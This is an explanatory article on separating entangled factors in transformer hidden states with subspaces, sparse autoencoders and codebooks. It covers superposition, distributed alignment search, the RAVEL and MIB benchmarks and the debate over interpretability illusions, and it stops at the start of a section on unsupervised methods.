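# Separating entangled factors in transformer hidden states with subspaces and discrete codebooks

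## What it means for factors to be entangled in a hidden state

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the hidden state (many papers say activation). In a large model the vector has thousands of entries. It encodes many properties at once, including the language of the text, the tense, the topic, the gender of the person under discussion, and many others that have no name. Any property that can vary like this is a factor, which papers also call a concept or an attribute.

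Interpretability researchers want to read or change one factor in a hidden state on its own, but factors are often entangled, meaning that reading or changing one also reads or changes another. For example, a vector that turns English output into French might also make it formal. Researchers try to separate entangled factors with two families of methods. One looks for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions that each carry one factor. The other replaces the continuous vector with entries from a finite list, called a codebook.

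### Directions, subspaces and projection

The residual stream is the running hidden state of one token on its way up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum,

$$h^{\ell} = e + \sum_{j \le \ell} (a_j + m_j),$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding (its starting vector) and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of layer $j$'s two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Each part applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its output back on. The stream itself computes nothing.

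Layers write to the residual stream by addition, so a vector that one layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it, and two layers can use different subspaces without interfering. An attention head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, describes a subspace of just three dimensions that GPT-2 uses as a channel between layers. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual entry of the vector to represent a factor, and finding a factor requires searching for its direction.

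The residual stream also has too few dimensions for each MLP neuron to have its own. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs up to that point contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Researchers usually assume that the stream represents factors linearly, so that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and the hidden state is roughly $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of the feature. How far this holds depends a lot on what counts as a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained on its hidden states distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". The survey also lists factors that no single direction can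 represent, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle and therefore need two dimensions. The claim that all features are single directions is therefore false, and the claim that some are is so weak that hardly any result could count against it.

A subspace covers both the single direction and the circle. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The projection matrix is $P = UU^\top$, and it splits any hidden state in two:

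$$h = Ph + (I-P)h.$$

$Ph$ is the part inside the subspace and $(I-P)h$ is the part at right angles to it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applies this split to a concept such as grammatical number, on the hypothesis that one subspace contains all the information about the concept and its complement contains none. The vector can always be split this way, but whether the factors separate with it is an empirical question, and there is good reason to expect that they may not separate cleanly.

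### Superposition

The reason is superposition: a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a model small enough to inspect completely:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each with a strength between 0 and 1 and usually 0. $W$ compresses $x$ into $m < n$ dimensions, and its column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The second step computes $x'$, an estimate of $x$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

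Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

with $I_i$ the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum rewards the model for representing a feature at all, and the right-hand sum charges it for overlap, which goes by the name of interference. The best solution keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the others. With the ReLU, and with only one feature active at a time, the charge becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a slightly negative $b_j$ wipes out small positive ones. In the experiments, a model with five features and two dimensions kept two of them when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon.

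Three features in two dimensions are enough to work through by hand. For features of equal importance and equal sparsity the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with unit vectors at 120 degrees:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every pair has dot product $\cos 120° = -0.5$. With $b = 0$ the model gives:

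| Active features (strength 1) | Hidden state $h$ | Linear readout $W^\top h$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

One active feature comes back perfectly. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel out altogether.

Now suppose someone steers this model by adding one unit of $W_1$. This changes the linear readout of feature 2 by −0.5. If feature 2 was fully on, its output drops to half. If it was off, the ReLU sets the negative readout to zero, so the output doesn't change. An experimenter who tests the edit only on inputs that lack feature 2 will therefore miss the side effect.

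Choosing the direction more carefully doesn't help much. Adding $W_1 + \tfrac12 W_2$ raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.75 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, but it lowers feature 3 by 0.75. Because the three directions sum to zero, the changes in the three readouts also sum to zero for any added vector, so raising one readout always lowers at least one of the others.

In a wide model each payment is small, but there are many of them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write the noise on feature $i$ as the sum, over the other active features $j$, of their strengths times the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j / s^2$, where $s$ is the common length of the vectors. For $r$ features in $m$ dimensions the mean squared overlap cannot go below

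$$\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}.$$

The triangle meets this bound exactly, since $r=3$ and $m=2$ give $\tfrac14$, the square of 0.5. When $r$ is much larger than $m$, the bound approaches $1/m$. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is then about 1/64, so a steering vector ten units long would shift the readout of nearly any other feature by about 0.16 in either direction. Wider models have less of this noise but still have superposition. In toy models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, Guo and colleagues found that narrow models left some features out entirely, while wide ones gave every feature a vector. At every width, the model represented more features than it had dimensions.

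All of this comes from synthetic data, and the toy-model paper states that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One result suggests that real hidden states may be more organized than they would be if features were independent. The toy models put features that tended to occur together at right angles when there was room, and put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) builds on a similar idea, that groups of mutually exclusive features share a subspace.

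### Readable, orthogonal, selective

Papers on "separate" or "disentangled" factors tend to run together three claims that can come apart:

- *Readable*: some vector $w_A$ exists for which $w_A^\top h$ predicts factor A. Such a vector, fitted to labelled examples, is a linear probe.
- *Orthogonal*: the direction or subspace of A is at right angles to that of B, so $v_A^\top v_B = 0$.
- *Selective*: adding $v_A$ to the hidden state changes A and leaves B alone.

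Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, sorted earlier work along similar lines, into measurement, subspace and intervention. They also proved what selectivity requires at the last layer of a model. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the vectors with which the output step scores A and B, then a steering direction $v_A$ has to satisfy

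$$w_A^\top v_A > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_B^\top v_A = 0$$

for every factor B that can vary independently of A. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the same demand in terms of probabilities, under the name causal selectivity: adding any positive multiple of $v_A$ leaves the probability of B where it was.

The condition relates a steering direction to a *readout* vector, not to another steering direction, so orthogonality between steering directions is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective steering. For example, suppose a two-dimensional state has French along $v_F = (1, 0)$ and maleness along $v_M = (0, 1)$. The two directions are orthogonal, and both factors are perfectly readable. Suppose also that French text in the training data was more often about men, and that a later layer has learned to score maleness with $w_M = (0.4, 1)$. Adding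 one unit of French then raises the maleness score by 0.4. Steering along $(1, -0.4)$ would leave that score unchanged, even though this direction is not orthogonal to $v_M$.

Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that steering vectors and probes transform differently when the coordinates change. If $h$ becomes $Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. The product $w^\top v$ stays the same, but the angle between two steering vectors generally changes unless $A$ only rotates and rescales. Park and colleagues showed that at the last layer, one can apply such an $A$ to the hidden states, with a matching change to the word vectors, without changing any output probability. Training therefore doesn't determine which angles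 are right. They propose choosing an inner product that makes independent factors orthogonal, and they estimate one from the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ of the model's output word vectors: $\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$. Lee and colleagues object that the theory covers only the last layer. They also note that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so a cosine close to zero is poor evidence that two factors are separate.

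Readability is the weakest of the three claims. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. It can also rely on a correlated factor. For example, if French text is mostly about men, signs of maleness help to predict French. A good probe also avoids directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, but that variation doesn't matter for steering, which pushes the state from one class to the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

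### Interchange interventions, mean differences and sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods for finding, testing or changing factors rest on one of three operations.

An interchange intervention tests whether a subspace carries a factor. The experimenter runs the model on a base input and on a source input that differs in the factor, then gives the base run the source's value inside the subspace and nowhere else:

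$$\tilde h = (I-P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}.$$

The model then continues its computation from $\tilde h$. If the subspace encodes the subject of a sentence, and the two inputs have the subjects Alice and Bob, the output should change from Alice to Bob and otherwise stay the same. Huang and Hahn rotate the state with an orthogonal matrix $R$ to get $\hat h = Rh$, split $\hat h$ into blocks of coordinates, and swap one block. The method is attractive because the inserted part is always a value that the model produces on some real input, but the combination of the two parts may be one that no real input produces.

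Mean-difference steering needs two sets of texts, one with the factor and one without. It averages the hidden states of each set, subtracts, and adds the result during generation:

$$\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=0], \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha\,\Delta\mu.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies the recipe to models that take images. It averages over pictures of two classes, adds the difference at every image token of one layer, and checks whether the caption changes to the other class. Any other difference between the two sets also ends up in the vector. If 70% of the French texts are about men and 50% of the English ones are, then in a linear model $\Delta\mu$ equals the French direction plus 0.2 times the male direction. Balancing the data fixes this problem, but it doesn't help with superposition or with factors that the model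 encodes nonlinearly. Mean-difference steering fails outright for nonlinearly encoded factors, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026).

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition directly. It is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

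In the common version, training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where the second term keeps the list sparse. That term does a lot of work. Without it, as Yao and colleagues note, one could mix the decoder's columns with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the feature list, and get the same reconstruction from completely different "features". To steer, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set one feature to a chosen multiple of its largest value in the training data, decode, and add back the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$ so that the SAE's own mistakes do not count as an effect. With a linear decoder most of this cancels. If $c$ is the new value and $d_i$ the decoder column of feature $i$, what remains is

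$$\tilde h = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i.$$

So SAE steering also adds a vector, and it must meet the same condition as any other vector to be selective. Mueller and colleagues found that features that each tracked a single factor often changed several factors when steered.

### Two remedies

The subspace method rotates the hidden state and assigns each factor its own block of coordinates. Values inside a block stay continuous, so a sentiment block can represent mild approval as well as delight, and the rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. Rotation does not remove superposition within a block. For example, it cannot give each of the triangle's three features its own axis, because the plane has only two dimensions. This may not matter if the features are three cities and a sentence can be about only one of them. The plane then holds a single factor with three values, and the useful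 goal is to keep other factors out of it.

Codebooks restrict the state in another way. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) argue in *Codebook Features* that no feature in a continuous vector is ever completely off, which leaves endless room for slight activations and interactions. Their method, a form of vector quantization, compares the activation with every code in a learned list and passes on only the sum of the $k$ most similar codes. With 1,024 codes and $k = 1$, the output carries at most ten bits.

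On the triangle, with $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ as the codes, one steers by replacing $W_1$ with $W_2$, which changes the recovered features from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Adding $W_2$ to $W_1$ would have given (0.5, 0.5, 0). However, $0.3\,W_1$ and $W_1$ now map to the same code, so information about strength is lost. A finite list of codes also doesn't separate factors by itself, because the matching rule allows one code to stand for "French and past tense" and another for "French and present".

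The choice between the two depends first on whether the factors are known. Someone with sentences labelled for tense can search for the tense subspace directly and check the result against the labels. Without labels, the method has to rely on a statistical regularity, such as sparsity or independence, and a person has to work out afterwards what each block or code means.

The next constraint is whether the model's weights may change. A rotation, an SAE or a codebook can describe a frozen model, and the findings then apply to the model people use. Tamkin and colleagues instead finetune the network to compute through the codes, which produces a different model. When they trained only the codes and froze the language model's weights, the model performed significantly worse.

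The last choice is whether to read a factor or steer with it. A monitor that flags French text only needs the factor to be readable, and a probe that relies on correlated cues can work well as long as the correlations hold. Steering needs selectivity. To check selectivity, one has to change the factor and measure the other factors in the output.

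## Finding a subspace for a factor that has labels

With labelled examples, that check can also serve as the training signal. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps a subspace's contents between pairs of inputs and adjusts the subspace until the output changes as expected from the labels.

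### How DAS learns a subspace

Suppose the factor is the continent of a city. The search then goes like this:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions $k$. Start from $k$ random perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$.
2. Carry out an interchange intervention on that subspace, with a prompt about Paris as the base and one about Tokyo as the source. This gives $\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + UU^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$.
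3. Let the model finish the base prompt from $\tilde h$. If the prompt asks for the continent of Paris, the target answer is now "Asia". The loss is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = -\log p(\text{Asia} \mid \tilde h)$.
4. Adjust $U$ by gradient descent, keeping its columns perpendicular and the model's own weights fixed. Repeat over many pairs, then test on pairs that played no part in training.

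The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the target answer.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

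and the output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and try to transfer only $x_1$. The output should become "true". Swapping the neuron $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", so an experimenter who looks only at single neurons would conclude that the network has no separate place for $x_1$. Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

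The same paper reports two larger tests, both with 100% accuracy. In the first, a network had learned to classify whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, and DAS found a subspace for each pair's equality. In the second, a model classified whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace for the entailment relation between the two words, but this subspace split into two parts, one for each word's identity. It stored the words rather than the relation, which can be computed from them, so even 100% accuracy doesn't show exactly what a subspace stores. The equality network had no such split.

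DAS can also search for several factors at once. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the general form, in which an invertible map turns $h$ into a vector $z$ with one block per factor and an extra block for activity that has no effect on behavior.

### A loss for the factors that must stay fixed

Nothing in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}$ discourages side effects. A subspace that contained everything the model knows about a city would turn Europe into Asia perfectly well, and French into Japanese too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore proposed multi-task DAS, or MDAS. For a target attribute $A$ out of a set $\mathcal{A}$, it minimises

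$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

Each added term makes the same swap on a prompt about a different attribute and penalises any change from the model's original answer. For example, after the value in Paris's continent subspace is replaced with Tokyo's, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The loss doesn't penalise side effects on anything that hasn't been listed and labelled.

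### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) to compare methods on this task. It covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
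| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

The experiments on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, used the 2,800 entities on which it did best. It answered 94–97% of the retained prompts correctly, so a wrong answer after a swap is usually caused by the swap. Source prompts are either questions about an attribute or Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

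Let $\mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x')$ be the model's answer to base prompt $x$ after a swap of subspace $F_A$ from source prompt $x'$. The base prompt is about entity $E$ (Paris) and the source about $E'$ (Tokyo). Then

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x') = A_{E'}\big],$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(F_A, x^*, x') = A^*_{E}\big],$$

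$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac12\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that get Tokyo's answer. Iso is the share of questions about other attributes that keep the answer for Paris. The benchmark's Entity split tests on entities absent from training, with familiar prompt templates, while its Context split tests on unseen templates with familiar entities.

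The scale is easy to misread, because an edit that does nothing gets an Iso near 100, a Cause near 0, and so a Disentangle score of roughly 50. The 2024 results on Llama2-7B, in percent, look rather different with that in mind:

| Method | How it picks the part to swap | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | directions of greatest variance, selected with a probe | 39.5 | 39.1 |
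| SAE | sparse features, selected with a probe | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | subspace whose removal defeats a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | learned mask over single entries of the state | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | the same mask, with Iso losses | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | learned subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | learned subspace, with Iso losses | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS scored highest on both splits, but it beat doing nothing by only 10 and 16 points. SAE features did no better than doing nothing, probably because most swaps changed little. On unseen cities, their Iso score was 81.9 and their Cause score 23.7. The whole-state swap scored below 50 because the model often gave neither the old value nor the new one. Its Cause and Iso scores add up to about 81, so this happened in roughly a fifth of cases.

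RLAP starts from probes. In the Context setting, linear probes predict nearly every attribute with 99–100% accuracy at layer 7, but swapping the subspace that such probes rely on scored only 50.9 on the same model and data. A subspace can therefore make an attribute readable without being selective for it.

The averages also hide the trade-off behind MDAS's lead. On unseen cities, moving from DAS to MDAS raised Iso from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowered Cause from 73.0 to 57.1. This is a good trade only if avoiding side effects matters more than making the edit work. On unseen verbs, MDAS reached an Iso of 90.2 but a Cause of only 8.8, and its total of 49.5 was below the 51.8 of plain DAS. For past tense, its Cause was 1.2, against 92.0 for DAS. The 986 verbs in RAVEL have 986 different past tenses, so the past tense identifies the verb, and with it the pronunciation and the definition. MDAS evidently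 avoided changing those two attributes by learning an edit that changed almost nothing.

### Why some attributes would not separate

Larger subspaces raised Cause and lowered Iso for nearly every method. The two extremes are clear: with $k = 0$ a swap changes nothing, and when $k$ equals the full width of the state it replaces everything. In between, a swap shifts the readout $w_B$ of some other factor by

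$$w_B^\top UU^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional state contains, on average, $k/d$ of $w_B$'s squared length. In Llama2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, that share is under 1% at $k = 32$ and 50% at $k = 2{,}048$. Training can place the subspace much better than chance, but with superposition, avoiding other readouts gets harder as $k$ grows. A small subspace, however, may miss part of the target attribute, and the part left outside still indicates Paris.

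Even MDAS did not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, so the cause is probably in the model or the data rather than in one training objective. Continent and language could be separated. Huang and colleagues describe the pairs that stayed entangled as ripple effects. If later layers compute a city's language partly from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan in the hidden state should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL counts that as a failure of isolation, although a consistent model would behave this way. The scores would be the same if the two attributes shared a set of directions, so the swap results can't distinguish the two explanations.

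Intervening on the continent subspace that DAS found also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Part of this entanglement comes from the answer format, because most time zone labels begin with the name of a continent, as in "America/Chicago".

Separation also depended on depth. For the country attribute, subspaces from early layers failed on unseen cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8, but Iso was still only about 0.5 there. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Interventions could therefore change a city's country eight layers before they could do so without disturbing much else.

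### What the 2025 benchmarks changed

The 2024 scores are now out of date, especially for SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 100,000 sentences per entity type and chose features with a linear probe. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs more fairly. They trained theirs on 500 million tokens and chose features with a learned mask that optimised Cause and Iso together. Their RAVEL test uses Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with two entity types (cities and Nobel laureates) and three attributes for each type.

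On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in a hierarchy, did best on RAVEL in the usual range of sparsity, and the standard ReLU design did worst. Scores rose when more than 400 features were active per token, well above the 20–200 that SAE researchers usually aim for. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse codes force several concepts into one feature. They also trained a combination of MDAS and a mask as an upper reference, which scored 0.87. This score is not comparable with the 65.6 from 2024 because the model, attributes and prompt selection all differ.

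Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods in general, put the methods side by side on two newer models. They kept three city attributes and balanced the test so that half the prompts ask about the attribute under intervention. Doing nothing again earns about 50. These are the accuracies at each method's best layer, in percent:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
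|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over entries of the state | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

The SAEs were large public ones, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, yet their features mostly did worse than the raw entries of the hidden state. DAS led in every column. It had the advantage of being the only method that could use the labels to shape its directions, while the others could only choose among existing ones. Its training objective in MIB also includes prompts whose answer should stay the same, so this version is closer to MDAS than to the 2024 DAS. Country remained the hardest attribute on both models.

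In MIB, DAS largely failed to find a variable for whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, though one might expect a model to store it. DAS did no better than chance on Gemma-2, and its best layer on Llama-3.1 reached 65%. This failure is reassuring, because a method that found a subspace for every hypothesis would be useless.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

It doesn't always. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the right output through a route that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$:

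$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. $h_1$ also follows the input but has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is connected but always 0. Swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output as swapping $h_3$ would give. This happens because the two inputs differ in $h_1$, and the swap transfers part of that difference to $h_2$, which can affect the output.

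MLP layers offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 internal activations and projects them down to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal space therefore have no effect on anything later (they form the null space of the projection). Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk. The model has to name the recipient, Mary. The factor was the order of the two names. Earlier work had traced this information from attention heads in layers 7 and 8, through the residual stream, to heads in later layers, with no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' scores a swap removed, with 100% meaning that the model no longer preferred the right name on average:

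| What they swapped at layer 8 | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its part that the later name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

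Removing a component that cannot influence the output on its own eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, but the effect survived in the residual stream. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that DAS had not located something the MLP learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects Makelov et al. describe reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid the null space of the next layer.

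They argue formally that the null-space test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion. But this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Swapping a subspace requires a unit vector, and with a unit vector the output is 5 again. They predict in a footnote to their reply that rescaling would widen the gap, but it closes the gap. The output is also 5 for the direction that avoids $h_3$, because the network has a single output and every remainder therefore lies along the same line. This toy network therefore can't show whether the test is fair.

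Makelov and colleagues concede a related point. Rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, so the distinction is more meaningful there.

The practical objections in the reply are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% flipped answers as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the gap measure can show a large effect even when the answer doesn't change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the gap is gone. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts,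 such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction may only return the source's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

Swapping the whole MLP's activations is probably the most informative control, because it doesn't depend on how one splits a vector. If replacing all of a layer's activations has no effect and replacing one direction has a large effect, then either the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, or the swap has created a signal. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely, since it would have to occur in a great many MLPs. The difference matters a great deal for the claim that the model stores the factor there, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model.

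Both papers favor the residual stream for this factor. Everything earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass the swap. Makelov and colleagues also checked that every subspace of GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 can affect at least one later component. The subspaces in RAVEL and the DAS subspaces in the MIB table are in the residual stream, so this problem is less likely to affect them, but it still can.

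### What a non-linear map can find

DAS searches only among rotations, so a natural response to a failure like the one with the carry is to allow more flexible maps. MIB suggests that the carry might have a non-linear representation. The underlying theory allows more flexible maps, since it requires only some map between hidden states and factors.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under what they call reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. Intuitively, a hidden state usually still distinguishes one input from another, so a powerful enough map can compute any variable from it and give that variable its own coordinates. Even a perfect swap score would then be no evidence of how the network itself works, because the computation happens in the map.

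A DAS result is meaningful only because DAS is restricted to linear maps, and that restriction assumes that models encode information linearly. If a model encodes some factor another way, DAS will miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A modest policy would be to report the linear result first and treat any gain from a more flexible map as a hypothesis that needs other evidence.

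### Layer, token and size

The best layer varies with the factor. In the RAVEL experiments, it was layer 16 for cities, and Huang and colleagues used layer 7 for the other four entity types. Going deeper eventually stops helping, because the model has already copied the relevant information to later tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that removing features for a word's first letter had no effect in late layers. Reporting only the best layer's score also inflates the result. In MIB, DAS scored 85 for continent at Gemma-2's best layer and 75 on average over layers. The layer should therefore be chosen on validation data, and the final score measured on a fresh test set.

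RAVEL swaps the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has probably gathered what it knows about the entity. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into two tokens, so the swap happens at "is". In the sentences about Mary and John, the order of the names was readable in this causal sense only at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy there at layer 8, and 3% with a direction spread over the 16 preceding tokens at layer 7. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the relevant token varies with the length of the question, so MIB lets the position depend on the prompt.

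A swap at the right layer and token can still fail if it covers too few attention heads. In the name task, swapping the attention output of layer 8 gave 48%, but swapping any single head in that layer gave 0%, including the two heads that earlier work had singled out. DAS found a usable subspace only when it searched across nearly all the heads together.

The number of dimensions is the least settled choice. One was enough for the order of two names, but the country attribute in RAVEL has 158 values. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and kept the best on validation data. For most attributes that was 512 or 2,048, although MDAS did well with about 4% of the state's dimensions. They learned only the $k$ vectors they needed instead of a full rotation. At $k = 128$, this took about 50 seconds per thousand training pairs on one graphics card, so trying several sizes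 is practical. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate takes on the source's value in proportion to its mask value.

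## Finding subspaces without labels

DAS can only find factors that someone has already thought of and labelled. Finding the rest requires a method that uses only the hidden states, so their statistics must distinguish a subspace that encodes a factor from an arbitrary one.

### Why separate subspaces might exist

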